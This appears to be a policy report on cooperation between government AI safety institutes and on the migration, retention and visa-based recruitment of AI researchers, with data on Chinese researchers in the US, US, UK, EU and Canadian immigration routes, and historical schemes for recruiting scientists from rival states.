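In a staff exchange, a visiting tester can learn things that are hard to write down, such as when to distrust a test score. Ordinary job moves also spread this knowledge, but one institute loses an employee. The AI Office hired a researcher from UK AISI and then lost at least two people to it in 2025. After a six-month exchange, the tester would return, though a guest without security clearance would not see the host's classified work.

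The International AI Safety Report, written by international experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the public research on advanced AI and its risks. A government with no testers of its own can use the report to brief ministers, but not to decide whether a model released last week is safe.

The United States matters most to all this cooperation because most of the leading developers are American. The table shows what information partners already lack because of secrecy and what would probably happen if the United States stopped taking part.

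| Form of cooperation | What secrecy prevents | If the United States withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Joint tests | Sharing unreleased models without the developer's consent, or classified attack methods | Partners could still test public models, but might lose early access to others |
| Shared methods | Publishing live test questions or details that help build weapons | Existing software would remain, without American updates |
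| Staff exchanges | Letting guests without clearance do classified work | Exchanges among the others could continue, with fewer experienced hosts |
| The international network | Discussing companies' confidential results freely | Members could still agree methods, but American tests might diverge from them |
| The International AI Safety Report | Including companies' secret data or classified findings | Authors could still use public research, but Washington might pay less attention |

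A partner can also withdraw much of its help without leaving the network. When the White House told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments, foreign governments stopped getting new public reports like those on DeepSeek. They may still receive some results privately, but a small country has no right to them.

UK AISI is the obvious alternative for small institutes that need help, but it too relies on developers' voluntary cooperation, and if every small institute depended on UK AISI, they would all repeat its mistakes. The EU's access to models is more secure because it has a legal right to test them. Other democracies could benefit if the Commission shared its findings, although it would have to protect companies' confidential information.

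Governments could also share incident reports, which requires far fewer specialists than testing models. By October 2026 OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If governments agreed to pass on such warnings within a day, Canada could check its public statistics sites soon after Australia learned of an attack. The first warning could describe the type of system and the method in general terms, and governments could share the exact flaw once the owner had fixed it.

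## Where AI researchers work and why they move

Assessment teams, AI companies and universities all recruit from the same small group of researchers, many of whom work outside the country where they grew up. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan) reports that the first 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg named for Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were all immigrants, seven of them from China. A government that wants to keep or attract such researchers needs to know how many arrive, how many leave and why. The best data are on Chinese researchers in the United States.

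### How researchers are counted

The simplest way to measure where AI researchers work is to count conference-paper authors by employer. AI World did this for every paper accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. Tsinghua University in Beijing came first and Google second, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. At another conference, mainland China and Hong Kong together accounted for more than half of the papers and the United States for about 32 percent (The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026)).

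An author's employer doesn't show where the author comes from, so MacroPolo, a now-closed research group at the Paulson Institute, used the country of the author's first degree as a rough guide. This method counts someone who grows up in China and goes to college in Boston as coming from the United States. The samples can also be small. For one early estimate, MacroPolo (2019) looked up 69 of the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames.

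Neither method follows anyone over time. If one author stops publishing at Stanford and another starts at Tsinghua, the totals change as they would if one person had moved. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to track individuals, either by reading their CVs or by using a publication database such as OpenAlex. These databases can confuse people who share a name. In 2025 the AI researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google, while another Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent. A program that merged their records could easily show the one who joined Google as having moved to China.

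All these methods miss people whose employers do not publish their work. Companies contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2022 but only six of the top 100 from 2024, although their share of notable new models kept growing, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). An engineer who trains frontier models at a secretive company may not appear in the data for years. Conference counts therefore probably understate the American share of the most advanced work, and they miss many of the people an assessment team would most like to hire.

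### Chinese researchers who stayed in America

The best evidence on retention comes from a study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) used MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors at NeurIPS 2019, 100 of whom had taken their first degree in China and were at US institutions that year. By 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

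Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still doctoral students or postdocs. The ten who went to China included two founders of start-ups, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

A loss of 13 people in six years is about 2.3 percent a year. With only 100 people in the sample, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 percent, and the share who went to China from 5 to 17 percent. Counting by employer is also slightly imprecise, because an American company can employ people in China, as Microsoft does at its AI laboratories in Beijing.

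A larger limitation is that the study covers only people who were already in America and had published a paper at a leading conference by 2019. Those who arrived later may leave more often, because they have had less time to build a career or start a family there and came during a period of closed borders, visa delays and open hostility between the two governments.

It also leaves out people who never came. Of all the 2019 authors with a first degree from China, 56 percent were studying or working at US institutions and 37 percent at Chinese ones. MacroPolo repeated its study with NeurIPS 2022 authors and noted that more of the Chinese group were staying in China, but it did not publish the share. By 2022, Chinese institutions employed 28 percent of all authors, up from 11 percent in 2019, while the US share had dropped from 59 to 42 percent.

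The Economist later applied MacroPolo's method to 600 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2025, written by almost 4,000 people. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reported that half of the researchers had started out in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. The share had already reached nearly half by 2022.

### The people behind DeepSeek

Research on the Chinese company DeepSeek appears at first to contradict the Carnegie result. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex to trace the careers of the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. In June 2026, they updated the work for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, after two more papers had brought the total to 356 people.

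Career records were available for 271 of the 356 people on the list. Of these, 145 people, or 53.5 percent, had only ever been at Chinese institutions. If the 85 people without records were included, the share would be 65 percent if all of them had stayed in China and 41 percent if none had. Not everyone on the list is a researcher. One 2024 paper listed 197 authors, including 30 people who labelled data and 17 who worked in business or compliance. Even so, the data show that a company can build a leading model with a team trained largely in China.

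The findings about researchers returning from the United States are much weaker. Eighty of the authors had been at a US institution, and most of them are now in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them had also returned. Length of stay did not predict who went back. Zegart and Johnston conclude that American institutions train researchers who then leave.

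But someone who settles in California for good is very unlikely to write a paper for DeepSeek, so its authors are a poor sample for estimating how many Chinese researchers leave America. For the same reason, the 13 long-stayers cannot show whether long residence makes people more likely to remain. Sheehan and Zhuang's estimate of retention is far better because they chose their group by where people were in 2019, before anyone knew who would leave.

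The OpenAlex records also probably confuse some of DeepSeek's authors with other people of the same name. The 2025 list of American institutions linked to DeepSeek's authors includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Houston, all unlikely places to find staff of an AI company. Such errors would tend to add foreign jobs that an author never held, so the share of authors who never left China may be higher than 53.5 percent.

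### Returns to China are rising

The longest recent count of scientists returning to China covers fields other than AI. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, describes a 2026 working paper by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou that tracked the scientists who wrote more than 600,000 papers in elite journals of chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science. The number of ethnically Chinese scientists who moved from a foreign institution to one in China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Nearly 10,000 returned over the whole period, more than half of them from the United States.

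The working paper identifies scientists of Chinese descent by their names, so a Chinese American who takes a job in Shanghai counts as a returnee. The number of returnees also depends heavily on which journals are included. An older study, described in Physics World, used Elsevier's much broader database and found more than 4,500 returns from the United States in 2017. The rising trend is more reliable than either total, but neither study shows how many AI researchers went back.

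The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is mainly press reports. By September 2026, more than a dozen very prominent scientists had left American posts for China that year, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). Its latest example was Chen Ye, a semiconductor specialist. Such reports do not give the number of equally prominent people who stayed, and a move may be less sudden than it looks. The physicist Duan Luming resigned his chair at the University of Michigan for a post at Tsinghua in 2018, but CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* points out that he had helped set up a quantum research centre at Tsinghua in 2010 and had held a second professorship there since 2011.

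### How most can stay while more leave

US government surveys of people who earned American doctorates on temporary visas report the number of graduates and the share who stayed. The table compares 2023 figures from the National Science Board's *Science and Engineering Indicators* (2026) with 2021 figures from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The figures cover all sciences and engineering unless the table names a field.

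| Graduates | Still in the US after about 5 years: 2021 | 2023 | After about 10 years: 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nationalities | 71% | 73% | 65% | 68% |
| Computing and mathematics, all nationalities | 79% | 75% | 63% | 76% |
| China | 88% | 83% | 81% | 85% |
| India | 79% | 86% | 77% | 75% |
| South Korea | 57% | 50% | 43% | 45% |

In the 2021 five-year figure for China, 12 percent of 14,250 graduates, or about 1,700, had left. In the 2023 figure, 17 percent of 15,850, or about 2,700, had left. The number who left rose by more than half, but five out of six graduates still stayed. Some of those who left will have gone to countries other than China.

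Older figures were higher. CSET found that 90 percent of the Chinese students who earned American science and technology doctorates between 2000 and 2015 were still in the country in early 2017, as Axios (2022) reported. The later data show more recent graduates leaving somewhat more often, but not a general exodus, since the ten-year stay rate for Chinese graduates rose between 2021 and 2023. Small changes in these figures may be chance, and even the rise in the ten-year stay rate for all nationalities was not statistically significant. The surveys stop in February 2023, so they do not cover reactions to the second Trump administration.

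### What makes people stay or leave

Comparing nationalities gives a rough idea of how much conditions at home affect whether graduates stay abroad. About 97 percent of Iranian graduates were still in the United States after five years, nearly twice the South Korean rate. American laboratories offer both groups the same pay and equipment, so much of the gap must come from differences in the jobs, politics and family lives they would return to.

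**Work and colleagues.** Chinese scientists abroad seem more willing to return when they can do good work in China. Between 2003 and 2022, the strongest Chinese scientists in America became more likely to return relative to weaker ones, and chemists accounted for almost all of the change. After returning, chemists outperformed similar colleagues who had stayed in America, while life scientists fell behind theirs. A study in *Science* found that young scientists recruited through a Chinese government programme later published more than their counterparts abroad (Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023)). These comparisons do not prove that better conditions caused the moves, because people who expected to do well in China were probably more willing to go.

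Sheehan told Nikkei that China offered few chances to do leading AI work five or ten years ago and now offers many. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, made the same point.

**Computing power.** The United States has far better access to advanced chips, which should encourage researchers to stay. The Princeton student had heard that Microsoft's researchers in Beijing could not use the same cloud services as those in America, and thought that, if so, joining a Chinese company would make more sense. This is hearsay from one student, and none of the studies described here measures how much computing power affects people's choices.

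Silicon Valley often pays two or three times as much as large Chinese technology companies, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, though she says the gap is narrowing. Most researchers who return to China have presumably accepted less money or received an unusually good offer. The pay gap helps explain why so many stay in the United States, but it cannot explain why more are leaving.

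In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The survey does not show how many left for that reason. Departures sped up in 2018, when the government began the investigations known as the China Initiative. But Chinese laboratories were also improving in those years, and the pandemic soon disrupted travel, so the timing alone does not show which factor mattered most.

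The share of new Chinese doctoral graduates who planned to stay in America fell slightly, from 81.8 percent in 2016–19 to 78.7 percent in 2020–23, while the Indian share rose from 87.8 to 88.4 percent. Both groups faced the same American job market, so something specific to the Chinese graduates probably caused the drop. It could have been suspicion in America, better jobs in China or both. A shortage of American jobs is unlikely to be the reason, because the share of Chinese graduates with a definite post in America rose from 54 to 60 percent.

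Sheehan and Zhuang say that people go home for varied and often personal reasons, but they did not survey the researchers in their sample, so we don't know how many of the ten left to look after a parent or because of visa problems.

### Keeping researchers and attracting new ones

Most established Chinese researchers are staying in America, so their retention can't improve much. Halving the Carnegie group's annual loss of 2.3 percent would keep about six more of the original 100 after six years. Changes in where new researchers go could matter more. If the share of top Chinese-trained researchers at US institutions fell from 56 percent, the 2019 figure, to 40 percent, America would miss out on 16 of every 100. The 40 percent is hypothetical because nobody has published a comparable recent figure.

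Some signs suggest that fewer people are coming to the United States. International enrolment in science and engineering at US institutions fell by 9 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. The main cause was a 24 percent drop in master's students from India, so the figure is weak evidence about Chinese doctoral students. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) found 19 percent fewer international moves by people with doctorates across all fields and countries.

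Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a web summary of its annual AI Index, gives an 89 percent fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States. However, the chart in the full report shows arrivals minus departures, which fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Fewer people may have come, more may have left, or both. The data also exclude researchers in China. On the same measure, Britain had a small net gain of 5.2 in 2025, while Canada, Germany and India had net losses.

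Retention is still worth some effort, because a few departures can matter a lot. In the Stanford data, scientists in China produced better-cited work after first collaborating with a returnee, with gains of about 8 percent in the first year and 15 percent three years later. The country the returnee left may lose a similar benefit to their colleagues, though the researchers did not measure that. It may still keep research ties with the people who leave. The economists Xie and Freeman found that returnees and Chinese scientists abroad were central to joint research between the two countries, although those ties began to weaken in 2018.

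Retention and recruitment also affect each other. Today's doctoral students will be the established researchers of 2035, and they can see how today's established researchers are treated. A government that makes it easier for graduates to stay also improves its offer to applicants. But at least 145 DeepSeek authors never left China, so other countries' retention policies cannot reach them.

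## Visas, nationality rules and recruitment programmes

A government may want foreign AI researchers to live in the country, work for domestic companies and universities, or join its own assessment team. These aims need different rules. A visa not tied to an employer suits a researcher who wants to found a company, but it does not let her read classified reports. A company can hire her once she has a work permit, but the government may learn nothing from her work there. The government may have to change the rules on who can hold a civil service job before she can join its assessment team.

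Take a researcher born in India who finishes a doctorate in machine learning at an American university in May 2027.

### Working in America after graduation

Her student visa would let her work for 12 months under Optional Practical Training (OPT), and for another 24 months because her degree is in a technical field. The work permit costs $520, or $470 online, according to Above the Law's *imminent changes to international student visas will have major impact* (2026). She must finish the first year of work within 14 months of graduating, so a slow decision on the permit would reduce the time she could work.

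In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed much higher fees for Optional Practical Training. Under *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), a student's university would owe $70,000 for the first work permission and $30,000 for the extension. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration proposes $70,000 fee for int'l students to work in US* (2026), DHS wants to deter fraud and protect American workers, and it calls the programme a "pipeline for cheap foreign labor".

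The fee is a blunt way to stop fraud, because a university would owe the same amount for a researcher joining a frontier laboratory as for a student in a sham job. The university also gets no share of graduates' salaries, so it might stop recommending them for the scheme. When The Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) was published, the rule had drawn more than 3,000 public comments and was not yet final. According to KSL's *Trump administration plans to charge international students $70,000 for work authorization*, DHS would wait 60 days after finalising the rule before charging anyone, and legal challenges are expected.

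In July DHS issued a rule that would have admitted foreign students for at most four years at a time, less than many doctorates take. A federal judge struck it down on 16 November, so students can still stay for as long as their course lasts, according to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026).

### The H-1B lottery and the $100,000 charge

To keep her after OPT, a company would normally apply for an H-1B, a temporary visa for jobs that require a degree. Companies compete for 85,000 places a year, 20,000 of them reserved for people with advanced American degrees, and a lottery decides who may apply. Since February 2026 the lottery has favoured better-paid jobs. A job at the highest of four wage levels gets four entries and a job at the lowest gets one, according to the blog MU Visa Advisor.

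The researcher would probably have three chances at the lottery while on OPT. If her chance of winning were 30 percent each time, she would have about a 34 percent chance of losing all three. If it were 60 percent, she would have about a 6 percent chance of losing all three. The weighting therefore helps a highly paid company researcher much more than one joining a small start-up. Universities, non-profit research organisations and government research bodies can skip the lottery.

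Trump's $100,000 H-1B fee of September 2025 applied mainly to workers whom employers brought in from abroad. Employers generally did not owe it for graduates who changed from a student visa while in the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee blocked again* (2026). So hiring a researcher living in Bangalore would have cost far more than hiring an equally good one already studying in Pittsburgh.

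Courts have stopped the government from collecting the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. On 8 June 2026 a federal judge in Boston ruled for 20 states that had sued, and in July an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling. Trump extended the fee to September 2027 anyway, as Mint's *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee hits legal hurdle* (2026) reported. A judge in California blocked it again on 30 September because the agencies had not consulted the public or considered alternatives. The government appealed on 9 October, and a third case is before an appeals court in Washington, according to Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* (2026). The fee was still blocked in early November.

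DHS has meanwhile proposed a separate fee of $103,265 under a different law. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) shows the calculation:

$8,777,488,035 in government immigration costs ÷ 85,000 petitions = $103,264.57, rounded to $103,265

These costs arise across the whole legal immigration system, including the immigration courts, so H-1B employers would pay for services that other people use. The calculation also assumes that employers would still fill all 85,000 places at the higher price. If they filled half, the fee would raise only about $4.4 billion.

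McKenzie pointed out that this fee, unlike the earlier charge, would cover companies that hire foreign graduates of American universities. If DHS finalises the fee, it would apply to petitions filed in 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026).

| Charge | Who would pay for our researcher | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OPT work permit, about $500 | The researcher | In force |
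| OPT fees, $70,000 and $30,000 | Her university | Proposed |
| Ordinary H-1B costs, about $2,000–$5,000 | Mainly her employer | In force |
| H-1B charge of 2025, $100,000 | Probably nobody, as she is already in the country | Blocked by courts |
| New H-1B fee, $103,265 | Her employer, if it is a company | Proposed |

The range for ordinary H-1B costs comes from Mint's *US midterm election 2026 results* (2026). If DHS finalised both proposals, the new fees for this researcher would total $203,265. A frontier company could pay that quite easily. The $103,265 fee, spread over the three years of a first H-1B, equals about 7 percent of a $500,000 salary but 34 percent of a $100,000 one. It would therefore hurt start-ups most and push some researchers towards the few companies that already employ most experts.

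### Routes for exceptional researchers

A strong researcher can avoid the H-1B lottery through the O-1A, a temporary visa for people with "extraordinary ability" that has no annual limit. The researcher needs a major award or at least three of eight kinds of evidence, such as influential research, judging other people's work or high pay. An American employer or agent must apply on the researcher's behalf.

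The US EB-1A visa requires extraordinary ability and leads to a green card, which gives permanent residence. Applicants can meet the first test with a major prize or three of ten kinds of evidence, and officials then judge the whole record. Applicants can apply for themselves rather than through an employer, so they do not lose the application if they change jobs.

The national interest waiver belongs to a lower category, EB-2, which is for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability. An applicant must show that her work has substantial merit and national importance, that she is well placed to advance it, and that waiving the usual job offer requirement would benefit the United States. Someone who develops tests for dangerous AI models might have a good argument on national importance but too few publications or prizes for the EB-1A.

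Without a waiver, her employer usually has to advertise the job and show that no suitable American is available. On 8 October 2026 the government suspended this procedure for eight companies, including Microsoft and Adobe. Microsoft had filed 18,189 such cases since October 2019. Its best-known researchers can still use the EB-1A or a waiver, but many of its engineers cannot.

The Labor Department has also proposed barring an employer from the procedure for two years after it lays off people in the same or a similar occupation at the same place. At present the employer only has to notify workers it laid off in the previous 180 days and consider them for the job. The department is taking comments until January 2027, according to Masuda Funai's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026). Under the proposal, most universities could no longer rely on the search in which they originally chose a professor.

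### How birthplace changes the wait

People who qualify for a green card can still wait a long time to get one. The law provides at least 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, some of which go to workers' families. It also generally limits each country to 7 percent of the combined total of family and employment green cards, according to Business Today's *EB 2 vs EB 3* (2026). The limit is based on country of birth, so a researcher born in Mumbai stays in the Indian queue even if she becomes a British citizen, although she can sometimes use her spouse's country of birth instead.

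The table shows how long people now reaching the front of the queue have waited. It uses the November 2026 dates in NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026), and these did not change in December.

| Place of birth | EB-1, including EB-1A | EB-2, including the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| India | 3 years 10 months | 13 years 1 month |
| Mainland China | 3 years 4 months | 5 years 2 months |
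| Most other countries | No queue | 1 year 8 months |

A new applicant may have a longer or shorter wait, depending on how many people are ahead of her. The queue can also move backwards. In July 2026, most countries had no EB-2 queue, but people born in India could not get an EB-2 green card, according to UT Southwestern's *July 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026). The State Department has warned that more reversals are possible, as Hindustan Times' *US visa bulletin December 2026* (2026) reported.

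For our researcher, the choice between EB-1 and EB-2 would matter much more than any fee. If she applied for an EB-1A in mid-2028 and waits stayed as long as they are today, she would receive a green card in spring 2032. With an EB-2 national interest waiver, she might wait until 2041. She should probably apply as early as she can, because the date of her petition sets her place in the queue, and she normally keeps that place if she later qualifies for a better category.

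These waits also affect government recruitment. Permanent residents normally have to wait five years before applying for citizenship, so even with an EB-1A she could not apply until 2037. A researcher born in Canada with the same record might be able to apply about three or four years sooner. A government that expects to need such expertise by 2030 cannot rely on either researcher becoming a citizen in time.

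### The same researcher in Britain, Europe and Canada

Britain's Global Talent visa is the closest match to the US EB-1A green card. Applicants normally need an endorsement from an approved body in their field or a prize on the official list, but not a job offer. Holders can work for a university, found a company or change employers without a new sponsor.

An applicant for an EU Blue Card needs a job contract for at least six months, suitable qualifications and a salary above a threshold that each country sets. Denmark and Ireland do not take part. The card suits a company in Munich that has already chosen a candidate, but it is less useful to someone who wants to move to Germany and then look for work.

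Canada's Express Entry system ranks applicants by points for factors such as age, education, language skills and work experience, and the government invites selected applicants to apply for permanent residence. A young researcher with a doctorate and good English would score well without being famous in her field. Her main difficulty would be not knowing when an invitation might come, since the required score changes between rounds.

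None of these routes makes people born in India queue as they do for an American green card. A government can use this advantage to attract researchers even if companies in its country pay less. A researcher with offers in London and San Francisco may accept a lower salary in London if she can change jobs freely there and plan where her children will grow up.

A partner's right to work may matter just as much to a recruit. Partners of Global Talent and Blue Card holders can normally take a job. Partners of O-1A holders cannot work on their dependent visas, and partners of H-1B holders can do so only in limited cases.

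### Government jobs for foreign experts

According to its *Careers* page, UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Applicants for policy and operations jobs must meet the civil service's nationality requirements, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, permanent residence or EU settled status. Indian citizens therefore qualify for both kinds of job, because India belongs to the Commonwealth, while Chinese or American citizens without British residence rights would normally qualify only for technical jobs.

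Security vetting is a further obstacle for recruits from abroad. A Counter Terrorism Check or Security Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting, the most thorough level, usually requires at least ten. Some roles don't require these levels. In an older advertisement for a *Cyber Security researcher*, the AI Security Institute required only a criminal record check and the government's baseline check, but strongly preferred people eligible for the Counter Terrorism Check. It also asked recruits to stay for at least 24 months, so someone arriving from abroad could become eligible for that check only as the minimum term ended.

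Most American federal jobs are open only to citizens. Agencies can make exceptions, for instance if they cannot find a qualified citizen, but spending laws restrict which foreigners they may pay. Foreigners cannot get an ordinary security clearance, though in rare cases an agency can give a foreigner with a special skill limited access to particular information.

The table sets out what this would mean for a newly arrived foreign tester.

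| Task | UK AISI | US federal testing centre |
|---|---|---|
| Build tests and run them on public models | Yes, in a technical role | Rarely as an employee, but possible at a university or non-profit |
| Test unreleased models | Yes, if the developer agrees and the role needs no higher vetting | Possible at an outside organisation, if the developer agrees |
| Advise ministers or senior officials in a policy post | Only if she meets the nationality rules | Usually not |
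| Use secret information | Usually after two years' residence and vetting | Only with rare, limited access |
| Work regularly with top secret information | Usually after ten years' residence and vetting | Not before citizenship and clearance |

Under the American visa system, a non-profit testing organisation could hire her fairly easily, because it would avoid both the lottery and the proposed H-1B fee. The government could then pay the organisation for her work. But her findings would reach officials through a contract, and she could not help them compare a result with classified evidence. Under the British arrangement, she joins the team from the first day, although a manager still has to keep some of the work away from her.

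A simulated network attack is a suitable project for a team of foreign and vetted staff. Foreign staff could build the network, run the models and read the transcripts. Vetted colleagues could decide privately whether the simulation resembles real attacks and which systems need urgent protection. The institute would have to record which details remain secret, or the vetted staff might give them away when asking for changes to the test.

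### How a recruitment office could work

Britain's Global Talent Taskforce and Fund, the EU's Choose Europe and a programme announced in Canada's 2025 budget all aim to attract researchers. China competes for some of the same candidates with its K visa, which is aimed at young people in science and technology.

A programme's budget is a poor measure of whether it works. If an office spends $15 million and 60 researchers arrive, it has spent $250,000 per arrival. But if 45 of them would have come anyway, it has spent $1 million per additional researcher. The office could estimate how many would have come anyway by comparing people it helped with similar candidates it could not help, including those who went elsewhere.

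The office should start from a specific vacancy, such as one for a person who can build realistic cyber tests or find faults in a model's scaffolding, because "top AI talent" is too vague to search for. Conference papers will reveal only some candidates, so technical staff could also look at open-source software and ask trusted researchers whom they would call about a difficult evaluation.

A future colleague should make the first approach, because a good candidate will have questions about the research that a visa officer cannot answer. The colleague could explain which models the team can test, what the candidate could publish and which subjects would be off limits. The colleague cannot promise her a civil service job, since British rules require fair and open competition, but the office can invite her to apply, give her exact interview times and keep track of her application.

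One caseworker should then handle the researcher's visa and employment together. In America, the caseworker would check whether she could qualify for an EB-1A before her employer spent money on another route. In Britain, the caseworker would consider whether a personal visa or sponsorship by UK AISI suited her better. A sponsored visa may be simpler at first, but she could need a new one if she left the institute.

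Her placement should depend on what she is allowed to do on her first day. A team that hires her for classified work and waits two years for vetting wastes much of her time. It could instead start her on public models and open research, and set a date for reviewing her vetting. If she joins a university, she could keep her laboratory and advise the government under a part-time agreement.

After a researcher from abroad accepts a job, the office should help her partner look for work and help the family find a school for any children. These services are cheap compared with her salary. Even when she likes everything about her job, the move can fail because her husband, a doctor for example, cannot practise in the new country.

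To retain a recruit on a visa, managers should start discussing her next post and visa renewal at least a year before her current post or visa expires. They should also ask people who leave what would have changed their minds. If 20 of them complained about the same visa office, managers would have reason to investigate it, though the complaints would not prove what caused the departures.

### What makes people accept an offer

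The evidence for this design is uneven. It is strongest for offering good work and good colleagues, and comes from the careers of Chinese scientists who returned home and of people UK AISI recruited from leading companies. Both examples are reasons to give recruits serious technical work rather than spend the whole budget on advertising.

Pay matters, as the Deloitte survey of younger workers found, but governments don't have to match the highest offers. The survey did not focus on researchers moving abroad, so it can't show how much extra pay would make up for a restrictive visa.

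In the 2023 data on American stay rates, Indian graduates were slightly more likely than Chinese graduates to remain in the country after about five years, but less likely after ten. India's longer green card queue may explain part of this. But the two figures describe different graduating classes, and job opportunities in India and China also changed over the period.

A recruitment office could collect stronger evidence without denying anyone a visa. If it could afford relocation help for only half of its candidates, it could choose them at random and compare the two groups' acceptance rates. With 100 candidates in each group, 70 acceptances with help and 50 without would be hard to dismiss as chance, but a difference of only 55 to 50 could easily be luck.

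### Jobs, fairness and poorer countries

The behaviour of some employers gives some support to the objection that foreign recruitment takes jobs from local workers. In October 2026 the US government settled a case against the software company Cloudera, which it accused of directing applicants for certain jobs to an email address that could not receive outside messages. Cloudera agreed to provide $1.4 million in back pay. The settlement does not prove every allegation, and we can infer little about AI laboratories from one company, but the government has a legitimate reason to check that employers advertise jobs honestly.

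That does not justify a large fee on every foreign graduate. Regulators can punish fake advertisements directly, and the weighted lottery already makes it harder to hire low-paid workers on H-1B visas. An experienced model tester may also create work for local engineers who build the tools she needs. The worry about competition is stronger for entry-level programming, so a government should not use a shortage of senior researchers to defend every technology visa.

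Some people object to giving AI researchers special treatment while nurses wait. DHS refused to exempt health workers from the weighted lottery, and nurse recruiters were among those who challenged the $100,000 charge. A government can defend a faster route for a few public-interest posts if it publishes the criteria and applies the same principle to other urgent shortages. It is harder to defend making two equally qualified researchers wait very different times because of where they were born. Supporters of country limits argue that the limits stop applicants from one or two countries from taking most of the places, but they do this by making people from populous countries wait longer.

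Poorer countries may lose people they educated at public expense. An Indian researcher in America can send money home, work with Indian colleagues or return with new skills, and some people study harder at home because they hope to move abroad. These benefits do little for a small country whose only AI institute loses its two best testers. A rich government could agree not to approach such an institute's staff directly, offer them joint posts that let them spend part of the year at home, and pay to train their replacements. It should not ban them from applying, because they do not owe their whole careers to the country where they were born.

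## Recruiting researchers from rival states

A rival state is one that the recruiting government treats as a strategic competitor, usually China or Russia. American officials may regret India's loss when an Indian researcher moves to the United States, but when a Russian researcher does, some of them count Russia's loss as a benefit on top of gaining the researcher. In 2022 the White House asked Congress to ease visa rules for Russian scientists, partly to "undercut Russia's innovative potential", as Bertrand reported for CNN.

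### The relative-gain argument

A researcher who moves from Beijing to Boston adds to American research and takes something away from Chinese research, so the gap between the two countries changes twice. Both changes are smaller than they look at first:

change in the gap = (work she adds − work she displaces − work her old country can still use) + (work her old country loses − work her replacement does − work her new country could have used anyway)

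Suppose a researcher would do 10 units of useful work in Boston or 8 in Beijing. The simple version of the argument adds the American gain to the Chinese loss, so her move to Boston changes the gap between the two countries by 18. But the change is only 7 if she displaces 2 units of American work, Chinese laboratories can use 3 through her papers, her replacement in Beijing does 5, and Americans could have used 1 through what she would have published in China. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

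Published papers and downloadable models reduce the effect of recruitment in both directions, since an engineer in California can study a Chinese model while its developers remain in Hangzhou. China can also replace many of the people it loses. At least 145 of DeepSeek's authors have worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Losing a typical engineer therefore does China little harm, but losing someone who knows how to organise the training of a frontier model could do much more.

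Scientists know more than they put in their papers, though. In *Immigration & Ideas*, Ganguli (2012) used the collapse of the Soviet Union to examine what Russian scientists brought to America. She found that Americans cited Soviet-era papers more after the scientists who wrote them moved to the United States, although the papers had been available before.

China loses as much when a researcher leaves for Toronto or London as when she leaves for Boston, so democracies that care mainly about China's loss have little reason to outbid one another.

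### Earlier schemes

From 1945 the United States brought in about 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians under Operation Paperclip, including the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. President Truman had excluded anyone who was more than a nominal member of the Nazi party, but officials who wanted the recruits rewrote some of their files. Arthur Rudolph, who had managed rocket production at a factory that used concentration camp prisoners, later managed the Saturn V rocket programme. He left the country in 1984 after the Justice Department investigated his past. The scheme delivered valuable expertise, but the officials who wanted the scientists should not have controlled the screening.

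The United States also lost one of its best rocket scientists. Qian Xuesen, who was born in China, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance because it suspected him of being a communist, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him and then kept him in the country until 1955, when they deported him. By then he wanted to go, and he went on to lead the development of China's missiles, so the relative gain went to China.

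In October 1992, ten months after the Soviet Union broke up, Congress passed the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992. It offered permanent residence to scientists and engineers with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced technology. Applicants did not need a job offer or an advanced degree. The original limit was 750 people, not counting spouses and children.

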